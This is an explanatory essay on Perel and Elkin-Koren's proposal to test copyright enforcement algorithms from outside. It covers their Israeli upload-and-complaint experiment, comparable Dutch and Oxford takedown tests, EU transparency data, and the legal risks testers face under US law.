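# "Black Box Tinkering": Perel and Elkin-Koren's proposal to test enforcement algorithms from outside

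## Why did the authors think disclosure could not hold enforcement algorithms to account?

Black box tinkering is a way of testing an automated system from outside, by feeding it chosen inputs and recording its responses without seeing how it works. The Israeli legal scholars Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren proposed it in *Black Box Tinkering* (*Florida Law Review*, volume 69, from page 181, January 2017) as a public check on algorithmic enforcement, the use of software to detect, filter, block or remove material said to break the law or a platform's own rules. They argued that platforms could publish a great deal about their software without becoming answerable for what it removes, and that the public should experiment on the software rather than rely on disclosure. They had run such an experiment on copyright takedowns at Israeli image and video sites.

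Perel was a postdoctoral researcher under Elkin-Koren at the University of Haifa from 2014 to 2016, according to Perel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Their undated conference abstract *Challenging The Black Box* already uses the phrase "black box tinkering" and lists legal prohibitions on it as an obstacle to public scrutiny. They chose copyright because its enforcement moved to software early.

### How platforms enforce copyright

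In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video to YouTube of her two toddlers dancing in the family kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music demanded its removal, and YouTube took it down. *Fair Use by Design* (Elkin-Koren, 2017) cites the case as an example of how online enforcement threatens lawful uses.

YouTube is a hosting platform, a website that stores and shows files its users upload, and such platforms risk liability when those files infringe copyright. Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, protects a platform from this liability if it promptly removes material after a rights holder complains, a procedure called notice and takedown. No judge reviews the complaint first. A platform may lose its protection if it ignores a notice but usually loses very little by removing a lawful video, so removal is the safer choice.

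The user can respond with a counter-notice. It must be signed, identify the removed material, give a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. Unless the rights holder then reports a lawsuit, the platform has to restore the material within about two weeks or risk losing its own protection. Lenz sent two counter-notices and the video was restored. Few users send one. Elkin-Koren blames the legal complexity of the procedure and the risk that the complainant will receive the user's personal details. Search engines don't even have to tell the owner of a page that they have removed a link to it.

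Lenz's defence was fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses under US copyright law. (Israel adopted a version of it about a decade before the article appeared.) A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work was used; and the effect on the market for it. For the kitchen video, a court would consider that it was a parent's home movie, that the song was a commercial pop release, that less than half a minute of it played in the background, and that the clip was unlikely to replace sales of the record. The statute sets no fixed weight for any factor. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a rights holder must consider fair use before sending a notice.

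Considering fair use takes a person time, and the volume of complaints has pushed people out of the process. According to Elkin-Koren, Google reported 558 million removal requests for its search results in 2015. Rights holders hire agencies whose software scans the web and files complaints automatically, and large platforms also use software to process them. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, found that these systems leave little room for human review and that a surprisingly high share of notices were of questionable validity. About one request in fourteen raised a possible fair use defence.

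Some platforms go beyond what section 512 requires by filtering uploads, which means blocking material when a user tries to post it, before anyone has complained. YouTube's Content ID compares each new video with reference files that rights holders supply. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, collect information about it or earn money from it. Had Content ID matched the Prince recording in Lenz's upload, Universal could have blocked the clip without sending a notice, and the dispute might never have reached court. Elkin-Koren describes the result as a reversed default. Material used to stay up until someone proved infringement, but material that software detects now comes down unless the rights holder has authorised it. The move towards constant filtering has continued, and platforms now use AI classifiers alongside the older matching tools. In *Algorithmic Enclosure*,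 Frosio still finds that lawful uses are blocked, decisions are opaque and remedies are weak.

### The case against relying on disclosure

Perel and Elkin-Koren had several reasons to doubt that disclosure could hold enforcement software to account in the way reformers expect it to hold governments to account. Disclosure here means whatever a platform publishes about its own rules, code or decisions, by choice or because the law requires it. Their doubts went against a respected tradition, for which they cite the old saying that sunlight is the best disinfectant and a more recent formula, "democracy requires accountability, and accountability requires transparency". They also remark that writers often use "accountability" and "transparency" interchangeably.

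Most people cannot read code. If a filter had stopped Lenz's video and YouTube had then handed over the source code, Lenz would have had a mass of text and no explanation. Perel and Elkin-Koren write of a "veil of code" that hides the criteria for a decision. They are right, but most people cannot read a company's accounts either, and auditors and journalists read those for them. Disclosing unreadable code fails only as a way to let ordinary users check a system themselves. Admittedly, Perel and Elkin-Koren most wanted that kind of check, since they hoped for "a meaningful and active interaction" between the public and the algorithms that regulate it.

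Systems that learn are harder to explain through disclosure. A patient reader with the right training can follow the steps of an ordinary program, but a learning system adjusts itself to its data, so anyone explaining its behaviour also has to know what "experiences", in a word the article quotes, it has had. A filter whose code is released in March may behave differently by June. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, agrees that publishing an algorithm's variables and their weights is too little, but proposes fuller disclosure that includes key information about the training data. Change over time also weakens Perel and Elkin-Koren's own remedy, because an experiment records only how a system treated certain files on certain days, though testers can repeat it without the platform's cooperation.

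Perel and Elkin-Koren also argue that disclosure gives users too much to read. They apply a familiar criticism of mandatory disclosure to platforms' terms, policies and notices, which few users read before clicking "I agree": the documents are too many and too long, and they compete for the same limited attention. Enforcement by software makes this worse because it produces millions of decisions. A parent posting a video of their children will not study all this to find out whether music playing in the background could be a problem.

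The companies that run the systems also have little legal duty to disclose how they work. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency must ordinarily publish a notice and invite comments before making a rule. Perel and Elkin-Koren see Google as a kind of private administrative agency, but the Act does not bind private firms. Firms can also plead trade secrecy. When the media company Viacom sued YouTube for copyright infringement, it asked the court to order the release of the source code for YouTube's search function and Google's own search engine. The court refused, citing the years of work and the investment behind the code. If a large corporation could not get the code during a lawsuit, an individual uploader had little hope. Still, the ruling settled only what one litigant could demand of another, and a legislature remains free to require more.

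Copyright law adds its own difficulty because its tests are vague. Judges ask whether a work shows enough "originality", whether a copy bears "substantial similarity" to it, and whether the use was permissible. Software needs more definite rules, so programmers must first turn these standards into what the article calls "codish" thresholds. Once someone decides how many seconds or what percentage of matching content counts as infringement, that threshold applies to every upload. In *Fair Use by Design*, Elkin-Koren gives the example of a program that could award a higher fair use score to a clip with less than 10 percent similarity to the original. Such a formula can still be ambiguous. The Lenz video contains only a fraction of a song, but that fraction fills much of the video, so the outcome may depend on which percentage the programmer chose to compute.

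In its first opinion in the Lenz case, in 2015, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a computer program might adequately consider fair use if it flagged only clips whose pictures and sound both matched the same copyrighted work and which consisted almost entirely of that work. Such a program would not have flagged Lenz's video, because she had filmed the pictures herself. The court dropped the passage from its amended opinion in March 2016. The essay *Algorithmic Fair Use* warns that users may gradually get used to whatever the automated system allows and come to take that for the law.

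The point about thresholds also weakens the case against disclosure, though, because a number is about the easiest thing a platform could publish, and Lenz would have understood it at once. The argument does show that a platform's written policy can be accurate and still leave out the rule its software applies.

A year before *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren published *Accountability in Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* (2016) in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*. They define accountability there as the extent to which decision makers must justify their choices, answer for their actions and bear responsibility for their failures, and they divide it into transparency, due process and public oversight. Lenz needed to know why the video was removed, a fair chance to contest the removal, and somebody outside the two companies who could examine how such removals happen. Disclosure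 serves the first need directly and the others only if people can act on what they learn. In the Stanford article, Perel and Elkin-Koren still looked for ways to promote transparency alongside public scrutiny. In the Florida article, they treat reading disclosures as passive observation and emphasize oversight that the public carries out for itself. They kept this view in *Guarding the Guardians* (2020), a handbook chapter in which they add that published data is only partial, which is a further barrier, and suggest that government agencies could tinker too.

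### What published data can and cannot show

One of the better counterexamples comes from Elkin-Koren's own research. In *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) used Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, to study a random sample of about 10,000 removal requests. Google had received the requests between May and October 2013, and they concerned sites on Israel's .il domain. Only 34 percent were about copyright. The rest complained of supposedly inaccurate, defamatory or misleading material, which a copyright procedure should not be used to remove. One sender submitted about 65 percent of the requests in the sample.

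The entry *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)* in the research database Copyright Evidence gives the exact sample size as 9,890. It also reports that 87 percent of the copyright requests targeted software. Roughly 10 percent of removals were questionable, and about 5 percent of the sample were probably wrongful removals of material that did not infringe. Nobody filed a counter-notice. In 85 percent of cases, the infringing material was still on the original page after Google had removed the link.

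Uploading test clips would have revealed none of this. Sending a platform an invented complaint shows how the platform responds, but only records of real complaints show who complains and about what. Records have also helped researchers assess the potential for abuse. Erickson and Kretschmer, reviewing two decades of research on takedowns, judged it real but probably overstated, since rights holders mostly pursue plain piracy and largely tolerate users' creative reuse. However, the archive holds only notices, and a filter that stops a video at upload generates none, so researchers have to study such filtering by uploading material themselves. Elkin-Koren concedes in *Fair Use by Design* that nobody can measure the uses that filters remove before they appear.

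Legal scholars writing in 2026 have challenged the excuses for secrecy more directly. They start from the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts on another's behalf but has its own interests. A company whose software makes decisions that affect the public is in that position, and it can use secrecy to hide bias or carelessness. The scholars propose that if the software's errors run heavily in one direction, or fall much harder on some groups than on others, the law should presume that the company must disclose more, a presumption the company could try to rebut. For a copyright filter, a warning sign might be many wrongful removals but very few missed infringements.

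On this view, disclosure can happen in stages and vary by audience, with a regulator seeing more than a competitor. The owner of a system that nobody can fully interpret can still describe its training data and design choices. Trade secrecy deserves protection only where disclosure would keep an innovator from recovering its investment. The fear that people will "game" a published rule is justified only in the narrow case where the rule is a poor proxy for what matters and people can easily change the relevant feature without becoming more deserving. A pirate who slightly alters the pitch of a stolen recording to escape a filter is gaming it, but a parent who replaces the Prince song with one in the public domain has removed the copyright problem.

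This answers much of the 2017 argument well, including the points about trade secrecy and unreadable code. But it also requires a trustworthy count of errors, which disclosure may not provide, and a company has little incentive to find its own errors. Outside testing could supply part of that count, and tinkering would then be a way to obtain disclosure as well as a substitute for it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 now requires large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision they take in the EU, and a public database of these statements opened in September 2023. The article's complaint that private firms have minimal transparency obligations therefore no longer fits Europe. *Automated Transparency* (2024) credits the database with revealing the scale of content moderation, but found that more than 99.8 percent of decisions rested on the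 platforms' terms of service, so readers can learn a good deal about private rules but very little about how platforms apply the law.

The platforms also supply the entries themselves, and early research found that these did not always match their other publications. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), the database receives daily records of individual decisions, while the transparency reports that the law also requires give periodic totals. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the two and found that Facebook and Instagram had declared heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports but had not entered one fully automated action in the database. LinkedIn's figures for automation differed by about 10 percentage points between the two sources, and X's inconsistencies were the worst. Some fields also have no fixed list of answers.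 *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) notes that platforms choose their own wording for the ground on which they found content incompatible with their terms, so two platforms may describe the same offence differently. The missing records of automation are the most serious of these defects for anyone trying to hold enforcement software to account, because they conceal whether software made the decision.

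The problems remain. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms make limited use of the optional fields that would put a decision in context, and that the database has no explicit way to represent some measures, such as actions against accounts. Volume is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017, because software can now do much of the reading that was too much for users, though it cannot recover information that a platform left out. Researchers have used large language models to connect individual statements to the clauses of the platforms' terms that they seem to rest on, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) applies such models to the database's categories.

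In the largest of the recent studies, *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), Tessa, Shahi and colleagues examined whether platforms moderated differently when the risk of manipulation rose. They analysed 1.58 billion decisions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported between March and October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. In their risk assessments, several platforms had described special measures for the elections, yet the reported patterns did not change significantly. Tessa and colleagues could not tell from the entries alone whether the measures made little difference or the structure of the database masked them. Posting the same harmless test material before and during the campaign would have provided at least a little evidence that did not come from the platforms.

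## How did the authors test Israeli hosting platforms, and what did they find?

Perel and Elkin-Koren had already gathered such evidence by uploading files to popular Israeli image and video sites and then complaining about the files. *The New Frontiers Of User Rights* (Elkin-Koren, 2016) presents the experiment as part of a larger study of copyright enforcement in Israel. The rest of the study used records. Plaintiffs filed 687 copyright lawsuits in Israel between 2010 and 2013, and only 11 percent of defendants in the online infringement cases raised fair use. Google received 7,091 requests to remove links to Israeli pages between July 2011 and December 2013. But these records reveal little about what a local hosting platform does with a complaint.

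The researchers chose the platforms using Israeli internet forums, which named the most popular sites for sharing files. The country's second-largest advertising company confirmed the selection. The university's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers told the platforms about it afterwards.

### What the researchers uploaded

The researchers uploaded three pictures to the image sites. One was a well-known copyrighted work with a © notice, and posting it infringed copyright. The other two did not infringe, though one of them also carried a © notice.

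The researchers prepared six clips for the video sites, two of them from the same copyrighted video. They cut one of these, 2 minutes and 42 seconds long, from the original, which can trigger automatic matching like Content ID's. They cut the other from a copy, which such software may fail to recognise. Three more were a short harmless video, a harmless 19-second video with a © notice, and a video of harmless photographs that carried a © notice and had infringing music on the soundtrack. The last was a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which the researchers classed as fair use.

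According to Copyright Evidence's *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, the researchers collected their data in 2013 and paired the clips with controls. For example, one clip combined harmless footage with copyrighted music, and another used the footage alone. If a site rejects the version with music and accepts the silent one, the music is the likely reason. If it rejects both, it may have a problem with the file format or may be blocking far too much. The harmless pictures allow a similar comparison. A site that removes only the one marked © is probably reacting to the symbol without checking who owns the picture.

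The infringing items also served as controls. If the test had used only lawful files, a site that never reads complaints would have left them all online and appeared to assess copyright claims carefully.

Some of the test clips were not closely matched. The clip with infringing music ran for 3 minutes and 22 seconds, more than ten times as long as the harmless clip with a © notice, so a site that accepted only the shorter one could have been enforcing a limit on file size.

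### One video through the six steps

The researchers first tried to upload the toddler's song to the video platforms. If an upload failed, they assumed the platform had filtered it. If it succeeded, they checked from time to time whether the clip was still there, since a platform can also scan files after accepting them.

If the clip was still online after 72 hours, they sent the platform a notice saying that it was probably hosting infringing material. When a platform removed the clip, they recorded whether it told the uploader, and whether its message gave a reason, identified the complainant or offered a way to dispute the decision. They kept checking whether the clip stayed offline. After two weeks they tried to upload it again, to see whether the platform now recognised and blocked it automatically. They also recorded how long each platform took to respond.

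A quarter of the sites that hosted the toddler video removed it after the complaint.

The clip resembles Stephanie Lenz's kitchen video, and Israeli law lists much the same four fair use factors as US law. Elkin-Koren writes that the platforms removed material that "clearly" qualified as fair use. But no court ruled on this clip, and some Israeli courts have also required the user to credit the original author, which parents filming a singing child seldom think to do. The researchers' view is still sensible because the clip, like Lenz's, is not a substitute for the recording.

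### What the platforms did

Elkin-Koren reports the figures for filtering and removal below. Copyright Evidence supplies those for how often platforms told the uploader.

| | Video platforms | Image platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of upload filtering | 25% | about 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a complaint | 50% | 12.5% |
| Removed non-infringing material after a complaint | 25% (toddler video) | one-third |
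| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Elkin-Koren concludes that Israeli platforms were inconsistent and therefore unpredictable. Some accepted files that others blocked, some removed lawful material because of a complaint, and some left infringing material online after a complaint. Perel made the same point at a conference at Tilburg University in May 2017. According to the intellectual property blog IPKat, she found no uniformity in takedown practice and no specific standard behind the removals.

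The 11 percent figure may be the most troubling one for users. Most of the image sites would not have told a photographer that they had removed a lawful picture, so the photographer would not have known there was a decision to contest. All of the video sites, by contrast, notified the uploader.

The low removal rates for infringing material are harder to explain. Elkin-Koren argues that fear of liability gives Israeli platforms, too, a strong incentive to remove anything on notice. Yet half the video platforms and seven-eighths of the image platforms left infringing material up. Perhaps they did not read the notice, or did not think it exposed them to liability. Israeli courts hold a platform liable only if it actually knew of the infringement, and a notice that a site was "probably" hosting infringing material may not have seemed enough to establish that.

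It is also strange that more image platforms removed lawful pictures than removed the infringing one, as if false complaints worked better than valid ones. This may be partly because each site had two lawful pictures it could remove and only one infringing picture. The small sample may explain the rest.

### How many platforms were there?

Neither Elkin-Koren's account nor the summary in Copyright Evidence gives the number of platforms. Erickson and Kretschmer (2019), in *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability*, repeat the main percentages, also without counts. A result of 12.5 percent is one in eight, and 11 percent is about one in nine. Nine image platforms would fit every figure in the table if one blocked the infringing picture, one of the remaining eight removed it after a complaint, three of the nine removed a lawful picture, and one told the uploader. Eighteen would fit equally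 well. Four or eight video platforms would produce the quarters and the half in the video results. These are guesses from arithmetic, but some of the percentages may each reflect a single site.

If one of four sites removed the toddler video, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the removal rate would run from below 1 percent to about 81 percent. That calculation treats the sites as a random sample, but the researchers chose the most popular platforms. In a country of Israel's size, a handful of sites may have made up much of the market, so the figures could describe Israeli hosting in 2013 fairly well but be a poor guide to other countries. Even within Israel, one site changing its policy could have moved a result by 25 percentage points. Elkin-Koren also describes no repeat trials, so a removal could reflect a settled policy or one employee's decision.

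Tests like this take a lot of work, which helps explain the small numbers. Researchers have to check each file regularly for more than two weeks on every site that accepts it. In a later review, Erickson and Kretschmer call such tinkering slow and resource-intensive, and ask for more transparent sources of data from the platforms.

### Software or a person?

Perel and Elkin-Koren wanted to examine algorithmic enforcement, but their experiment could not establish that an algorithm had made any particular decision. They treated a failed upload as a sign of filtering, but uploads also fail because a connection drops or a file is too large, and some sites have a moderator approve files before they appear. A site that refused the infringing clip and accepted a harmless control of about the same size very probably did so because of the content, though a person could still have made the decision.

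The test could also have missed some filtering. Both infringing film clips came from one video, so a platform with a working filter but no reference file for that video would have accepted both. The 25 percent figure may therefore be either too high or too low.

The evidence that software made the decisions is weakest for removals after a complaint. A small image site that gets a few complaints a week has little reason to automate its replies. Copyright Evidence sensibly describes the wrongful removals as failures of "human/algorithmic systems". Response times might have helped to distinguish human decisions from automated ones, since a removal within seconds in the middle of the night suggests software, but Elkin-Koren does not report them.

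Researchers have come closer to making this distinction on YouTube. Erickson and Kretschmer describe a study by Jacques and others of 1,839 music parodies, which relied on the different messages YouTube displays for videos blocked by Content ID and videos removed after a manual request. The researchers attributed 32.1 percent of the takedowns they measured in 2016 to the algorithm and 6.4 percent to manual requests. They could do this only because YouTube disclosed the reason, which gives some support for combining disclosure with outside testing.

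### The Dutch test of 2004

Nine years before the Israeli uploads, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom ran a similar test. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes how the group placed a text from 1871 on web pages at ten Dutch internet providers. Its author, Eduard Douwes Dekker, who wrote as Multatuli, died in 1887. The first line contained the date of the work, and the last contained a statement that it was in the public domain. Posing as a lawyer for an invented "E.D. Dekkers society", the group then wrote to the providers from a Hotmail address, claiming the copyright and warning them that they would be liable if they did not act immediately.

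Seven of the ten hosting companies removed the text. Yourhosting did so within three hours and told its customer by phone that the infringement was "a fact". iFast sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth unprompted, and later removed the page.

EDRi's *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text* (2004) reports that five providers removed the text after one or two e-mails and two more did so after sending a questionnaire. The invented lawyer answered the questionnaire by repeating the claim and adding a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and the two providers checked neither. Only XS4ALL showed any sign of having looked at the page, and it had a lawyer explain that the copyright had expired. UPC refused because it could not verify a Hotmail address. Freeler never replied to the complaint, so one of the three correct outcomes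 may have been due to neglect.

This small test is easier to interpret than the Israeli one. Nas names the providers and describes what each did, so a reader can count the removals and see that in several cases people made the mistakes. Erickson and Kretschmer object that a provider's staff cannot be expected to recognise every literary work in the public domain, but the page stated its own legal position, which weakens the objection. However, the Dutch researchers used no infringing text, so they could not tell whether the providers that left the page up would have removed an infringing one. The Israeli design was better in this respect, although its published percentages do not show how any single platform treated both infringing and non-infringing files.

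The Dutch removal rate of 70 percent is far above the Israeli rates of a quarter and a third for lawful material. Repeated complaints probably explain much of the gap. Elkin-Koren describes one notice for each file, but the Dutch lawyer wrote again whenever a provider failed to act. Wanadoo and a host called LaDot removed the page only after a second complaint, and iFast did so after a threat of legal action. Only two of the ten providers, Yourhosting and Tiscali, acted on a single message, which is close to the Israeli result. Repeated complaints might therefore have led to the removal of many more of the Israeli files. The Dutch customer, however, had instructions to stay silent whatever happened, and Nas expected most real customers to reply.

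### Comparing the results with American practice

The law differs too much for the Israeli percentages to carry over directly to the United States. Israel had no statute setting out a takedown procedure, and its courts applied general rules on contributing to someone else's infringement. To keep its protection under section 512, an American platform has to take reasonable steps to tell a user about a removal, so the Israeli image sites' failure to notify users would be much more serious there.

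American law also requires more of the person complaining. In 2003 researchers at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider, then complained on behalf of an imaginary Mill foundation. The British provider removed the page within a day. The American provider asked for a statement that the complaint was made in good faith, and the researchers did not pursue it further. Erickson and Kretschmer think such requirements may deter abuse. That is reasonable, but the comparison involved only one company in each country, and the Dutch questionnaires suggest that a dishonest complainant will fill in a form.

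*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* provides much better evidence on American practice. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices. Most of the providers still received few complaints and had people review them. A smaller number received so many that they had automated the work, and some had added upload filters or let trusted rights holders remove material directly. Several admitted that they removed material in doubtful cases because a lawsuit could ruin them. An experiment can't uncover that motive, but the researchers had to rely on what companies chose to tell them in confidence.

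Urban and her colleagues also examined a random sample of more than 1,800 removal requests from the 108 million that the Lumen archive received between May and October 2013. Nearly all had gone to Google's web search. One in 25 requests targeted material that was plainly not the work the sender claimed to own, which implies more than four million such mistakes in six months. Including requests with less obvious problems, such as a vague description of the work, 28.4 percent were questionable. In a separate sample of more than 1,700 requests to Google's image search, 70 percent were questionable. However, one person had sent over half of the requests, and the share falls to 36.8 percent without them. Google helped fund the research but had no say in the methods or results.

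Perel and Elkin-Koren call this study's findings "very exciting". The study also makes their own experiment more useful, because the American researchers had to judge from the paperwork whether each complaint was valid, while the Israeli researchers knew which of their own complaints were false. The two groups studied different halves of the process in the same year, but on different services and under different laws, so multiplying their percentages would not give a valid estimate of how much lawful material disappeared.

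## Is it lawful to test a platform this way?

Anyone who repeated the Israeli test in the United States could face a claim for damages over the false complaints, and almost every other step also carries some legal risk. Perel and Elkin-Koren discuss these risks mostly under American law.

### Opening an account

A tester usually has to register before uploading anything, often under an invented name. In 2017 this step alone looked risky because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If a platform's terms forbid false information, a prosecutor could argue that a tester with a fake account had no authorisation. Perel raised this risk in the 2017 Tilburg talk and, according to IPKat, called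 for a safe harbour for research, a rule that protects researchers from liability if they meet certain conditions.

Four researchers and a journalism group had already sued the US government over the Act in June 2016. Two of the researchers, the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to know whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fake job seekers, advertise fake jobs and compare the rankings. The plan amounted to black box tinkering, and they admitted that it would break the sites' terms. Mislove testified that the risk of exposing students to prosecution weighed heavily on him.

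The US District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (March 2020) that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. To violate the Act, a user has to bypass an "authentication gate", for example by using someone else's password. The court reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give poor warning of criminal liability, and that making it a crime to break them would turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". Wilson and Mislove would log in with passwords they had created for their own tester accounts, so they would not bypass an authentication gate.

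That decision came from one trial court and does not bind other courts. The court left open whether a cease-and-desist letter could withdraw a researcher's permission to use a site, and whether using false or borrowed business details to pass a check would break the law. The second question could matter for takedown tests, since a platform may verify a complainant's identity before acting.

A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the Act for the whole country. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He had a valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The majority held that this was not a crime under the Act, which calls for a "gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot enter that part of the system, and the motive is irrelevant. On this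 reading, a tester who uploads a clip through the ordinary upload page does not break the Act merely because the purpose is research. The Court also observed that the "damage" and "loss" for which an owner can sue under the Act focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A platform embarrassed by a published test would struggle to show harm of that kind.

The Court did not say whether only a technical barrier counts as a gate or whether a written policy might too. In the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the law professor Orin Kerr, whose work the majority cited five times, says that the decision "doesn't answer everything". According to an analysis in Lawfare, one footnote hints that the test might depend on authentication, as in *Sandvig*. The Justice Department further reduced the risk of prosecution in 2022, when it told prosecutors that creating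 fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites does not by itself justify charges.

In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over software that acts for a user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the ruling may give developers some protection from anti-hacking claims when an AI agent follows a user's directions. Cooley warns that the result depends on the facts and that a more autonomous agent might still create liability. The ruling matters to testers because such agents could do the repeated uploading and checking that made the Israeli test so slow. But the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* quotes a footnote in which the court says Amazon can still regulate its users through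 its terms of service.

### Uploading the files

Copyright owners have the exclusive right to copy, display and perform their works, and posting a film clip can infringe all three rights. The infringing items in the Israeli test, which the researchers needed as controls, were therefore its riskiest part. Perel and Elkin-Koren propose using material made for the study or getting the owner's consent.

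Both solutions have drawbacks. No filter will have a reference file for a song that the researchers have just written, so a platform that accepts the song may still have an excellent filter. Such purpose-made material is much better suited to testing how platforms handle complaints. A well-known work posted with the owner's consent can test a filter, since the software cannot detect the consent, but an owner who likes strict filtering has little reason to help. A researcher without consent could plead fair use for a short, noncommercial clip posted only briefly, but would then depend on the same uncertain doctrine that the test is meant to examine.

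Section 1201 of US copyright law separately forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. Uploading a file and recording what happens does not circumvent such a measure. Breaking into a filter to read its code probably would, and so would copying the test clip from an encrypted disc. The permanent exemption for encryption research is too narrow to help, because it covers the study of encryption technology, and a copyright filter is not encryption technology.

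The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions, which last three years. The current set (Federal Register, 2024) allows people to copy short portions of films from protected discs for criticism, comment and some teaching. Testing whether a filter catches a posted clip does not clearly fit any of these purposes, so a tester would do better to start with an unprotected copy.

In the same round, researchers asked for an exemption to study whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. They argued that section 1201 kept them from getting round safeguards such as account authentication. The Copyright Office recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the research "simply is not within the scope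 of 1201". The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services, so an exemption would not have solved them.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, disagreed and wanted an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research, but without the condition that researchers use lawfully acquired devices or have the system owner's permission. It agreed that section 1201 would not reach most of the proposed work, but thought certain prompts might count as circumvention, and it accepted researchers' accounts of a "chilling effect". The Librarian urged Congress to take up the wider question.

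The refusal is less damaging to outside testing than it sounds, because researchers don't need an exemption if research through a platform's ordinary interface falls outside section 1201. But a platform can still close a tester's account, and an exemption from copyright law wouldn't require the platform to reopen it.

### Sending a false complaint

The complaint is the hardest step to defend. An American takedown notice must include a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorised to act for the copyright owner. The imaginary foundations in the Dutch and Oxford tests could not honestly have made that statement. Perel and Elkin-Koren worked under Israeli law, which had no such statutory form, and they suggest that researchers elsewhere get the copyright owner's permission.

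A person who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing is also liable under section 512 for the resulting damage, including legal fees. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal under this provision. A researcher who complained about the toddler video while believing it to be fair use would be making such a misrepresentation, even if the songwriter had authorised the complaint. Removing one clip from the tester's own account would cause very little damage, but a lawsuit about it would be expensive. The researcher could instead send a truthful notice that only identifies the song and its owner, but a platform could properly reject it as incomplete.

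Platforms have good reason to object to any general licence for false complaints. They already receive many bad ones, and people who send them in bulk would claim to be doing research. False notices also take up time that reviewers could spend on genuine complaints, which matters most at a small host where one employee may handle them all. Perel and Elkin-Koren ask researchers to keep any harm small, and they discuss harm to a site's reputation and "denial of service", in which a flood of traffic makes a site unusable. Nine thousand automated uploads might do this to a hosting platform, though nine won't.

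Tests can also harm other users. A stranger may download an infringing test clip, and a fake job advertisement can waste an applicant's time. Wilson and Mislove planned to label every fictitious profile and posting as fake. This precaution works better for testing ranking software than for testing takedowns, because a video labelled as an experiment would alert any employee who looked at it.

The employees who read the complaints are also subjects of an experiment they never agreed to. Perel and Elkin-Koren accept deception only as far as the study needs it, and want researchers to explain it to the subjects afterwards. They sensibly followed this rule themselves, since warning the subjects would have spoiled the results. But an ethics committee's approval does not bind a platform or a court, and most members of the public, whom Perel and Elkin-Koren wanted to test algorithms themselves,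 have no committee to ask.

### Breaking the platform's terms

Facebook's terms at the time of the article barred users from doing anything "unlawful, misleading, malicious, or discriminatory". An invented identity or a false complaint is misleading. Perel and Elkin-Koren also noted that courts had enforced clauses in click-through agreements that set where a lawsuit must take place, so a tester might have to defend a claim far from home.

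Platforms' terms remain a serious barrier to outside research. The Berkman Klein Center's *Data enclosure by digital platforms* (2026) summarises a study by Perel, Ohad Somech and Elkin-Koren of the terms of 279 platforms. They found that privacy regulation had helped platforms restrict outsiders' access to data while expanding their own freedom to use it and share it with partners. Kadri's *Digital Gatekeepers* (2021) describes how platforms have used their legal power over access to "scare and sue" unwanted visitors, including academics and journalists.

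The social media company X has done so more than once. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had automatically collected posts for research criticising the platform, alleging that the nonprofit had breached its terms. The judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and, in the *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)* (2024), described the suit as an attempt to punish the defendants for their speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* reports that the institute and other civil liberties groups had argued against letting companies use contract claims to recover for harm to their reputations. X appealed, and the groups defended the dismissal in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024).

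The test behind X's dispute with the watchdog group Media Matters is closer to tinkering. According to X's complaint, Media Matters set up its account to follow extremist accounts and large brands, then refreshed the feed until advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. Choosing inputs is part of testing, although X called this manipulation. A fairer objection is that such a test shows what can happen on a platform but not how often, which is a reason to report the method clearly.

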